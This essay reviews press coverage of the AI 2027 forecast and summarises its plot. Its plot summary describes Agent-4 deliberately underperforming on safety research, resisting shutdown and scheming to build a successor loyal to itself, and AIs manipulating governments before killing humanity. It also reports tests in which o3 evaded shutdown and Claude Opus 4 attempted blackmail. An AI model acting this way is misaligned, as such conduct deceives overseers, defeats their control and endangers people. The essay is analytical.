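# How columnists and interviewers treated the AI 2027 scenario

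## What did AI 2027 say, and what did its authors claim for it?

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about the near future of artificial intelligence (AI) that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over the work of AI research, surpass the best humans in every field by the end of 2027 and, in one of two endings, kill humanity in 2030. The five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They offered it as a scenario forecast, a concrete story that represents their best guess about the future, and did not claim that events had to go that way. Newspaper columnists and interviewers began discussing it the day it appeared, and many of their arguments depend on details of the plot and the exact wording of the authors' claims.

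### The authors and the 2021 post

Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, studied philosophy before he turned to AI. His reputation as a forecaster rests on *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a blog post from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he objected that most storytellers start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality runs from past to future. He instead wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and so on. He stopped at 2026 but meant to continue until the story reached utopia, extinction or something equally final. When he posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021), he said he expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly, and he challenged anyone who would later hold the errors against him to produce a story of their own from 2021 that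 was as detailed and more accurate.

OpenAI hired him in 2022 to work on governance, and the promised sequel did not appear while he was there. He resigned in 2024, worried that the company was putting products ahead of safety. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put about $2 million of his equity at risk, though he eventually kept it. He then founded the AI Futures Project and wrote the sequel with others.

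Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) cite the 2021 post as a reason to take *AI 2027* seriously. They concede that the post got many things wrong but credit it with foreseeing chain of thought (a model writing out intermediate steps before it answers), spending more computing power on each answer, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million. Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and withdrew the claim in the next line. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as the post predicted, and AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2022 rather than 2025. The predicted rise in AI propaganda had not come.

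Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the post with Kokotajlo year by year and called its predictions frighteningly accurate. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies would build new chip factories. He had also expected developers to get useful AI agents by training language models on games, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. His forecast that political camps would retreat into separate internets, each with its own technology, was wrong. He had been too cautious about chatbots, expecting hundreds of millions of people to talk to them regularly in 2026 when, by his account, the number was already in the billions.

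Of the other authors, Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a programme at an American research institute. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Dean was a computer science student at Harvard who specialised in AI hardware. Alexander, a well-known blogger, volunteered to rewrite the text to make it enjoyable to read, and said he deserved no credit for the forecast itself.

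### The story up to October 2027

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito. They bungle tasks in comic ways, the better ones cost hundreds of dollars a month, and few people use them. Coding agents, however, sometimes save programmers days of work. Kokotajlo and colleagues invent a company called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, and place its rivals three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Its first success is Agent-1, which it uses internally before releasing it in early 2026.

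China's leading company, DeepCent, which is also fictional, trails by about six months. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research and to gather chips at a huge site beside a nuclear power plant. Late that year a cheap version of Agent-1 throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it trains continuously. The company's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself onto other servers and evade detection, and OpenBrain keeps it in-house. In February Chinese intelligence steals the model's weights, the huge file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with enough chips can run it. An appendix describes the theft in detail: the thieves use an insider's credentials to copy a 4% fragment of the weights from each of 25 servers,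 and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The President orders cyberattacks in return. They do no serious damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

Agent-3 follows in March. It is the scenario's first milestone, a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do the work of the best software engineers faster and more cheaply. It also reasons in what the authors call "neuralese", long strings of numbers passed around inside the model, so researchers can no longer follow its thinking by reading it in English. By June most people at OpenBrain have nothing useful to add. In July the company announces that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) and sells a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public. AGI has no agreed test, but the term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. By August the White House sees an arms race and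 asks the Pentagon to draw up plans for strikes on Chinese data centres.

Agent-4 arrives in September, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues different goals from those its developers intended. OpenBrain is about to let it design its successor, so it doesn't try to escape. It plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company's rules. Evidence of the scheme then emerges, though it falls short of proof. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as though they had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal states also detect thoughts of deception and takeover during tasks that give no reason for them. AI 2027 adds in a note that such a scheme might very plausibly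 go unnoticed.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The leak causes a public outcry, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story splits in two at the committee's vote.

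### The two endings

In the race ending, the vote is 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes a quick fix by amending its written rules and retraining the model a little, which removes the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose only aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By the end of 2027, AI is superintelligent, meaning better than the best humans at every intellectual task, and Agent-5 is advising much of the American government. It gets its way through ordinary lobbying done extremely well. The authors deliberately avoided a plot that depends on an AI being able to talk anyone into anything.

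During 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrible new weapons, DeepCent's AI makes the same case about America in Beijing, and both governments set aside special zones for robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace that replaces the rival systems with a shared one, Consensus-1. People on both sides welcome the peace because Consensus-1 supposedly serves both nations, but it actually serves the two AIs that designed it. Humans live for a while in idle luxury. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that they are in the way of its factories and solar panels, releases biological weapons in the major cities, and sends drones after the survivors.

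In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside experts and questions isolated copies until they contradict one another. This exposes the deception, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its engineers go back to an older model, remove the neuralese and build Safer-1, whose reasoning they can read. Safer-1 speeds up research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses emergency powers over industry to transfer rival American companies' computing power to it.

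Because the researchers can now see what a model is thinking, they can tell which training methods produce the intended goals, and the next models are aligned. In April 2028, Safer-4 is superintelligent. China has been less careful, and its AI is misaligned. It secretly betrays China by agreeing with Safer-4 on a treaty that averts war and leaves America on top. Around 2030 a bloodless coup brings elections to China, and a world government forms under the United Nations' name but obvious American control. Humans survive and begin to settle the solar system. A committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AIs, and Alexander thinks "technofeudalism" is a fair word for this arrangement.

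### From automated coding to superintelligence

Both endings depend on an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The authors track it with a number they call the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain, with AI help, makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as its people would make alone in a week and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues give these values along the way:

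| Date in the story | System | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, organised like a company | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human researcher | 50 |

In AI 2027, coding is automated first because AI researchers spend much of their time producing software, and because a computer can check whether code works, which makes it easy to train AI on. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before. Experiments still need computing power, and Agent-3 still lacks what researchers call taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. So OpenBrain uses its AI programmers to build training exercises for that skill. Once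 the AI has it, humans no longer contribute to the research, and each generation of AI designs a better one.

The authors attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms, and the multiplier applies only to that half. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold. Research with a high multiplier still reaches the same limits, but sooner. If human scientists would have exhausted a line of improvement in five to ten years, an AI with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days.

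For the stages after the superhuman coder, the authors estimated how long human researchers alone would need for each step, then shortened the estimate to allow for AI help. A separate statistical model supplied the date of the superhuman coder. In the resulting timeline, the progress from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months, from March to December 2027. Factories and regulators hardly affect this period because the whole process takes place on computers, and robots come later. Alexander (2025), in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, describes the result as a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world.

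### How training could produce the wrong goals

To build a modern AI system, developers write a document of rules and principles, which the authors call the Spec, and train a neural network until its behaviour seems to match, rather than coding its goals line by line. They can't reliably check whether the network has adopted the rules or has only learned to appear to follow them. In one of the authors' examples, human raters gave higher marks to answers that cited sources, so models learned to cite sources and made them up where none existed.

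An appendix applies this to Agent-3 and Agent-4. Developers first train a network to predict text, which teaches it to imitate every sort of author. Then they train it to behave as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and in the story this works. The next stage, long practice at difficult tasks, undermines that training because it rewards success whether or not the model follows the rules. The model's idea of honesty loosens to allow convenient phrasing, and lying becomes acceptable when a task requires it. The model also comes to want information, resources and approval for their own sake. At first it pursues them in order to be helpful, since they are useful for almost any task, but reasoning through that connection every time takes effort, and training gradually removes the reasoning.

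After this training, Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to its makers, without plotting against them. Agent-4 has had far more of the same training, under supervisors that no longer understand it. It is driven to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare its attitude to the Spec with that of a chief executive who complies with regulations only as far as he must. They call all this speculation and say researchers have reached no consensus on what goals such systems would have. They also say Agent-4 might quite plausibly care about people to some extent.

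### What the authors claimed

The introduction to AI 2027 makes claims of different strengths. It predicts outright that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact over the next decade, greater than that of the Industrial Revolution. The PDF edition calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. The story itself "represents our best guess about what that might look like". Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their "goal is predictive accuracy". They also describe the task as impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war, but worth attempting for the same reason that armed forces rehearse a conflict over Taiwan.

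The authors say they are less confident about the later parts of the story. Up to the end of 2026, they were mostly extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, they thought progress from an AI that matches a competent research engineer to one better than all humans at everything could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they depict. By October 2027, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than themselves, which they liken to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

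The authors say explicitly that AI 2027, including its slowdown ending, is not a recommendation. They first wrote the race ending, which seemed to them the most plausible course of events, and then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down is the better choice where the two endings split, but they reject many of the decisions in both and promised their own policy proposals later.

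AI 2027 was supported by research supplements on computing power, the arrival of the superhuman coder, the speed of progress after it, the goals AI systems might acquire, and security against theft. The authors wrote the narrative one period at a time, and several times discarded it and started over. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which participants play companies and governments. They also offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few specific claims. He valued the scenario as a complement to ordinary forecasting, because writing down every step shows whether the steps are consistent, and because people who argue in abstractions often misunderstand one another.

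### The modal year and the median year

What the authors meant by the year in the title depends on the statistical distinction between mode and median. The modal year for an event is the single most likely one, while the median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. When a forecast has a long tail of later possibilities, the median can be much later than the mode.

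In an invented example, a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and less in each later year. The modal year is 2027, because it has the highest chance. The chance that the event has happened rises from 20% by the end of 2027 to 36% by the end of 2028, 48% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2030, so the median year is 2030. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year.

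In his blog post on the launch, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's modal year for the intelligence explosion was 2027. Kokotajlo's median had also been 2027 when the project began in the summer of 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. The rest of the team, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander admitted that they kept the story in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying, and partly because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year. He suggested that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team saw roughly a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly. The scenario's own website had no note on the difference between the modal year and the medians until November 2025, by which time the authors' dates had moved again.

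## How did newspaper and magazine columnists present it in 2025?

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, published a column about AI 2027 in the week it came out. Kokotajlo and Lifland had invited him to their office the week before so he could question them before its release. The licensed copy in a Malaysian newspaper, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), misleadingly puts "Opinion" at the front of its headline. Roose does not belong to the *Times*'s opinion section, unlike Ross Douthat, who interviewed Kokotajlo six weeks later. As a technology columnist, Roose reports on his subject and may also judge it, and he kept most of his own judgement for the last three paragraphs.

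### Kevin Roose's column

Roose opens by narrating the plot in the present tense: Chinese spies have stolen America's AI secrets, the White House is hurrying to retaliate, and engineers at a leading lab have discovered that their models are starting to deceive them. He then tells readers that these are not scenes from a science-fiction screenplay. A few paragraphs later, he describes the document as "rigorously researched science fiction" that uses the authors' best guesses as plot points. These statements appear to conflict, but he seems to mean that the authors made up the events and did real research to choose them, which is close to what they claimed. His only support for "rigorously" is that the group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions. He doesn't mention the research supplements, so readers have to take the rigour on trust.

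He presents the work as a forecast that a writer, Scott Alexander, then helped turn into a narrative. Lifland described it to him in the same way: "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging". This treats the story only as a way to present the forecast, and the column omits another part of the authors' case for the format, which is that they wrote each period on top of the last to see whether the steps held together. In the column, Kokotajlo defends the format only as an "elegant, convenient way to communicate your view to other people".

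Roose describes San Francisco as full of rival sects that each claim to know how AI will turn out, and says some predictions have come as manifestos. He names *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and *Situational Awareness*, a report by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that circulated widely among policymakers. The comparison associates Kokotajlo's group with influential writers but also makes it sound like one more sect.

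In a small office in a Berkeley co-working space that houses several AI safety groups, Kokotajlo wrote four abbreviations on a whiteboard: SC (superhuman coder), SAR (superhuman AI researcher), SIAR (superintelligent AI researcher) and ASI (artificial superintelligence). If current trends held, he said, the first would arrive in early 2027. The second, able to oversee teams of AI coders and make new discoveries, would follow by the middle of the year. The third, able to build smarter versions of itself, would come in late 2027 or early 2028, and the fourth soon after. The passage outlines the intelligence explosion for newspaper readers in a few lines. Its timeline is slightly slower than that of the published story, in which superintelligence exists by December 2027.

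Roose admits that all this is fantastical. He writes that the AI tools of the day can barely order a burrito through DoorDash, a food-delivery service, without getting stuck. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because the agents in the scenario's first scene are just as clumsy. AI 2027 and its doubters agreed that AI had such failings but disagreed about how quickly AI that could write code would remove them. Roose goes on to report that AI 2027 predicts the blind spots will shrink once AI speeds up AI research.

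The one outside critic in the column is Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research lab in Seattle. Farhadi, who had reviewed the report, said that he was in favour of projections and forecasts, but that this one appeared to rest neither on "scientific evidence" nor on the way AI was actually developing. He runs a laboratory that builds AI systems, so his opinion of current progress deserves some weight. As printed, however, his objection includes no example of evidence that the report left out, and it isn't clear whether he was rejecting the calculations in the supplements, the plot, or the whole idea that AI could soon outdo people. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't answer him in the column.

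Roose partly defends them. He concedes that some of their views are extreme, and notes that both men have ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement popular among technology workers that has given dire warnings about AI for years. But he also points out that some of Silicon Valley's largest companies are planning for a world after AGI, and that some predictions that once seemed crazy have come true, such as machines passing the Turing test by appearing to communicate like a human. Neither point is strong support for AI 2027. Companies raising money to build AGI have reasons to plan for it in public, whether or not it is near. The Turing test is only one successful prediction, and a reader would need to know how many similar ones had failed.

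Roose's doubts are more specific than Farhadi's. He agrees that powerful AI is coming soon, but he isn't convinced that superhuman coders will automatically pick up the other skills they would need to reach general intelligence, a step the scenario places between March and September 2027. AI 2027 doesn't assume that the skills will come automatically, since OpenBrain builds exercises to train them. His doubt still applies, because nobody had shown that such exercises would work, and the date depends on their working within months. He also questions the forecast's assumption of smooth, exponential progress with no major bottlenecks.

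He also sees risks in the dramatic form. Measured scenarios can turn into apocalyptic fantasies, and writers who want a gripping story may overlook duller outcomes, such as one in which AI is well behaved and causes little trouble. In the final paragraph he concludes that this kind of forecasting is worth doing, though he disagrees with some of the predictions and doesn't commit himself to any about 2027. If powerful AI really is close, he argues, people will need to start imagining "some very strange futures".

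### Two endings and a misleading date

Roose's summary ends the scenario in late 2027, with Agent-4 making a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week and threatening to go rogue. In AI 2027 itself, the committee then votes and the story splits into branches that each run to 2030 or beyond. Roose mentions neither the vote nor the split, and he doesn't say that one branch ends with AI killing humanity using biological weapons and drones.

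The column includes some of this material in a changed form. Roose asked Kokotajlo what would happen after 2027 and whether life in 2030 would still be recognisable. Kokotajlo looked out of the window and admitted that he wasn't sure. If things went well, he said, most people's lives might be much the same, while special economic zones full of robot factories made everything they needed. If things went badly, "Maybe the sky would be filled with pollution, and the people would be dead?" Roose describes his tone as nonchalant. Kokotajlo had spent much of the previous year helping to write out both outcomes in detail and was about to publish them, but a reader of the exchange would think he was speculating on the spot.

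Omitting the endings also weakens one of Roose's own criticisms. He worried that dramatic storytelling would leave out the boring futures. The endings would have been his best evidence, since AI 2027 has no branch in which AI turns out to be merely useful, and even the hopeful ending includes a coup and a world government.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained about this sort of coverage. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, part of a series in which MIRI staff write for themselves and not for the institute, opens with annoyance at "people covering AI 2027 burying the lede", meaning putting the main news beneath something less important. For this researcher, the main news was that the AI 2027 authors saw a strong chance of all humans being effectively dead within six years. The researcher held much the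 same view, but thought loss of human control was most likely in 2028 instead of late 2027, and considered the difference hardly worth arguing about.

The complaint doesn't name an outlet, but it describes Roose's column well. He does report that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, but in brackets, about a third of the way down, as an example of the group's extreme views. There are reasons for placing it there. The figure was one author's estimate from the year before and covered catastrophes short of extinction, and leading with it would have made the column about Kokotajlo's opinions instead of the new document. It is harder to defend ending the summary before the race ending, because that leaves out where the authors thought events were heading.

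On the date, the column errs in the other direction, making the authors sound surer than they were. Roose writes that they expected AI to surpass human intelligence in the next two to three years. That matches Kokotajlo's view, but his colleagues' medians were later. Kokotajlo is mostly to blame, since he told Roose, "We predict that AIs will continue to improve", and went on to say that they would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". In the same week, *Introducing AI 2027* asked whether the team thought things would move so fast and answered "Sort of no". The MIRI researcher wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody associated with the project expected events to go as fast as the story. A columnist relying only on the interview could hardly have guessed this.

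MIRI's researcher also explains why the story differs from what its writers expected, which bears on Roose's reservation about smooth progress. AI 2027 was written by asking at each step what was most likely to happen next. That method leaves out surprises, because any particular surprise is unlikely. The researcher's examples of surprises that could delay AI are heavy tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, and the exposure of an important chief executive as a criminal. If, to use invented numbers, ten such events each had an independent 10% chance of happening before the end of 2027, the chance that none happened would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. A step-by-step story would include none of the ten, even though there would be about a 65% chance of at least one happening.

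Surprises can also speed up progress, and the researcher gives a hardware breakthrough as an example. But a lucky event would speed it up less than firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation would delay it, so on balance the unknowns push the date back. The researcher compares this to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a building or software project will take because the plan assumes that nothing goes wrong. Forecasts for AGI on two public sites, Metaculus and Manifold, were skewed in the same way, with the most likely date around the end of 2027 and the median in 2031. The researcher admits the comparison is rough, because the sites' questions were about AGI and AI 2027's forecast was about superhuman coders.

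Roose was right that the story is unrealistically smooth, and the researcher agreed with him in almost the same words. Roose took the smoothness as a reason to be wary of the prediction, while the researcher saw it as a known side effect of telling a single story and thought the danger remained because 2031 is also soon. The researcher expected people to look back on AI 2027 and judge it too fast, and wished the authors had warned of that more prominently than in a footnote and a few other places. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about modal and median years to their introduction in November 2025, after most of the year's coverage had appeared, and said it was there "to prevent misunderstandings".

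AI 2027 predicts how the press will behave. MIRI's researcher quotes its entry for May 2027, in which the media are among those who continue to underestimate the pace of progress, partly "because it sounds like science fiction". The researcher called this prediction spot on. The prediction is convenient for its authors, since anyone who accepts the story can count a sceptical column as a small confirmation of it. Journalists might underestimate AI because it sounds like science fiction, or they might doubt AI 2027 because it is wrong, and their doubt would look the same either way.

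### Vox, The Week and *The Atlantic*

Kelsey Piper also began with the plot in her 23 May column for Vox, *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025), whose headline goes on to ask how realistic the forecast is. Roose puts the reader in 2027 and narrates, whereas Piper asks the reader to imagine that the progress of the past few years continues for a few more. She first lists that progress. AI systems had gone from writing a few reasonable sentences to producing passable think-tank reports, from no working code to mediocre code on small projects, and from surreal images to short fake videos that could convince people. She then introduces a company that builds an AI to train other AIs, pulls ahead of its rivals, and in 2026 releases systems that can work more or less as employees. Piper openly states the premise that the trend continues in her first sentence.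 Roose mentions it in passing at the whiteboard, "if current trends hold", and again near the end, as something he is wary of.

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* covers the plot more fully than either newspaper-style column. It describes the 50-fold speed-up in research, the whistleblower and the committee at which the scenario splits. It also points out, as American writers tended not to, that most other countries have no idea how far AI has come because the labs in the story stop releasing their best systems. When those countries learn of the race from the *New York Times*, they can do nothing about it. The review simplifies the politics by saying that both governments nationalise their AI projects, while in the story the US government goes no further than contracts and a joint committee with company leaders. It recommends reading the document both as a forecast and as speculative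 fiction.

In mid-2025 The Week, a magazine that summarises other publications, ran a digest about AI 2027 headlined *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, but gave the scenario only two paragraphs. The digest begins with Judd Rosenblatt in the *Wall Street Journal*, who described a test in which OpenAI's o3 model rewrote its own code to avoid being shut down. It then describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read fictitious emails suggesting that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him. The two paragraphs on AI 2027 come next and rely entirely on Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI. The digest ends with Steven Levy of *Wired*, who allowed that fears of an apocalypse might be overblown but wrote that the leaders of almost every big AI company expect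 superintelligence soon and admit that controlling AI is still "a work in progress".

None of the quotations from Rosenblatt and Levy mentions AI 2027. They concern real experiments and real companies, but The Week places them on either side of the scenario as though all three were about the same thing. This makes the scenario more persuasive, because readers reach it just after reading about two alarming tests. The tests are relevant to AI 2027's claim that training can produce goals developers didn't intend, but not to whether AI will automate AI research by 2027, which the scenario's date depends on.

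The subheading of The Week's digest promises a "scary and vivid" new forecast. The phrase comes from Marcus, whose *The "AI 2027" Scenario* called the document a "scary and vivid manifesto". The digest also gives his view that it is "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and that people almost certainly have many years, if not decades, to prepare. The editors took the phrase from a hostile review and used it to advertise the document under review, changing "manifesto" to "forecast". The headline question also has the wrong year, since the killing in AI 2027 comes in 2030. A reader of the headline could fairly conclude, on 1 January 2028, that AI 2027 had wrongly predicted the end of the world.

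The scenario took up a single sentence in *The Atlantic*. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), published on 21 August, is about the mood of people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, whom the subheading describes as "more panicked—and harder to dismiss". It focuses on Nate Soares and Dan Hendrycks, who each lead an organisation devoted to preventing that outcome. Soares told Wong that "We've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place because the industry was moving too fast, and Wong found the whole group drifting towards fatalism. He cites AI 2027 as one piece of evidence for this, describing it as a long and detailed hypothetical scenario, by "apocalypse-minded researchers", for how AI could become all-powerful by 2027 and then extinguish humanity.

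That one sentence gives extinction the prominence MIRI's researcher had wanted, and the words "hypothetical" and "could" keep it accurate. But it omits the slowdown ending, so AI 2027 becomes purely a prophecy of doom and fits Wong's theme of fatalism better than the whole document would. Roose, who was profiling forecasters at work, left out both endings, and Wong, who was reporting on despair, left out one. In each case, what remained suited the article.

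### AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

Several writers introduced AI 2027 to contrast it with a more sober document. Joshua Rothman, in *The New Yorker*, and Ethan Zuckerman, in the British monthly *Prospect*, both used "AI as Normal Technology", a paper by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had previously written the book *AI Snake Oil*.

Zuckerman's column *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (Prospect, 3 June 2025) opens by saying that the best way to get attention in technology is to make bold claims, and gives Kokotajlo as the example. Zuckerman presents AI 2027 as one man's prophecy. In his summary, AI agents will be better than humans at almost everything within two years, an arms race between America and China follows, and the reader gets a "choose your own adventure" ending. If people fail to heed Kokotajlo's warning, AI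 releases a bioweapon and drones kill the survivors.

Zuckerman, unlike Roose, told his readers in *Prospect* how the bad ending goes, but he got some details wrong. He puts the bioweapon in the mid-2030s, when the story has it in mid-2030, and he describes a theft by Chinese state intelligence as corporate espionage. His larger change is to the ending, which in the story depends on a committee of ten voting on whether to keep using one AI system, but in his version depends on whether "we" take a prophet seriously. This gives the plot a moral, although *AI 2027* had said the plot was not a recommendation.

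He contrasts Kokotajlo's view with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, which changed the world without creating a new species or requiring people to rebuild their laws and politics from scratch. They distinguish between making an advance in a laboratory, turning it into a useful product, and getting that product adopted across society. They argue that the later stages take decades, even if language models keep improving quickly. Hospitals have tried AI that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but it has often failed on real wards. Self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because roads produce so many rare situations, such as a box falling off the lorry in front, and a system needs a lot of experience to handle each one.

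Zuckerman's best example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously overtake them. Nine years later the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. Roose's column included no failed forecast like this one. Its only example of a bold prediction about AI was the Turing test, where the prediction came true. Neither example settles the matter, but Hinton's error is closer to what AI 2027 predicts for jobs, because he assumed that once a machine could do the task, the occupation would disappear.

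The pairing is weaker evidence against the scenario than it seems, because the decisive changes of 2027 take place inside OpenBrain's data centres, not in hospitals or on roads. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay only what comes afterwards, particularly the large numbers of robots in factories, and a sceptic could object to that part of the scenario. To dispute the date itself, a sceptic would have to show that AI research, like driving, has rare cases and awkward real-world obstacles. That may well be true, since experiments fail for many reasons, but Zuckerman doesn't argue it.

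Zuckerman says he is deeply sympathetic to the "normal technology" view, but by the end he objects to the word "normal", because it implies that AI behaves in ways people can understand. His example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For about a day in May 2025, it answered most questions with debunked claims about a "white genocide" of South African farmers, even when people had asked about the weather. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got an explanation from Grok, which attributed the answers to its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company sends along with every question. She suspected that an engineer had made a mistake in those instructions. Zuckerman adds that Grok's explanation may have been plausible but false, a possibility he thinks Kokotajlo might favour.

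Either version supports Zuckerman's claim that AI is strange, but they differ a good deal in how well they support Kokotajlo. If Tufekci was right, Grok followed its owners' instructions, but too often, and the fault was human. Agent-4 does nearly the reverse, hiding its own aims from its owners. Zuckerman, who had been programming for more than 40 years, was making a more general point. He writes that for most of that time programmers made mistakes and computers followed the instructions exactly, but now the computers are unpredictable too. He took from AI 2027 the idea that developers don't fully control what they train, and didn't use its date or plot.

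Columnists' pairing of AI 2027 with Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as normal technology* had consequences for both writers. By September, they reported in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the paper had become the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it, planned to finish a book in late 2026, and included a comparison with AI 2027 in the guide. Later in the year, people from both teams wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), which shows that the columnists had overstated the contrast.

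The agreement depends on the idea of strong AGI, which the essay in Asterisk magazine defines as AI that can learn, adapt, cooperate and work alone at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they do. Both teams accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to reach top marks on existing tests by 2028, but think this won't mean it can do the corresponding jobs. Unless strong AGI arrives first, they expect AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029 and to remain unfit for work that demands very high reliability. The teams mainly disagree about whether and when strong AGI will come, and what will happen then, so a columnist in 2025 could describe Mayo's radiologists or a hopeless burrito order without contradicting either team.

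### Who accepted the date?

| Author | Outlet and date | Genre | Use of AI 2027 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roose | *New York Times*, April 2025 | Reported column | Main subject, with a visit to the authors | Worth doing; doubts that coding skill leads to general intelligence |
| Zuckerman | *Prospect*, 3 June 2025 | Column | Foil for "AI as Normal Technology" | Bold claims, but AI is too strange to call normal |
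| The Week | The Week, mid-2025 | Digest of opinion | Headline, and two paragraphs based on Marcus | None of its own; Marcus calls it fiction |
| Wong | *The Atlantic*, 21 August 2025 | Reported article | One sign of growing alarm | None on the scenario; the alarm is harder to dismiss |
| Inference Magazine | Inference Magazine, undated | Review | Main subject | Worth reading as forecast and as fiction |

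None of these writers endorsed the 2027 date. The MIRI researcher, who was not a journalist, came closest, naming 2028 as the single most likely year for humans to lose control. Roose thought powerful AI was coming soon but declined to say how soon. Wong took a similar position, but he was assessing a group of people and their fears, and never said what he thought of the scenario's timetable.

Zuckerman used AI 2027 as a foil, as did Marcus in the quotations The Week chose. Marcus treated the scenario as an example of fiction passing for science. Zuckerman used it as an extreme so that he could place his own view between it and that of Narayanan and Kapoor. The Week's coverage is hard to classify because it quoted Marcus dismissing the forecast but ended with Levy, who was worried. Inference Magazine advised reading the document in two ways, which leaves the date open.

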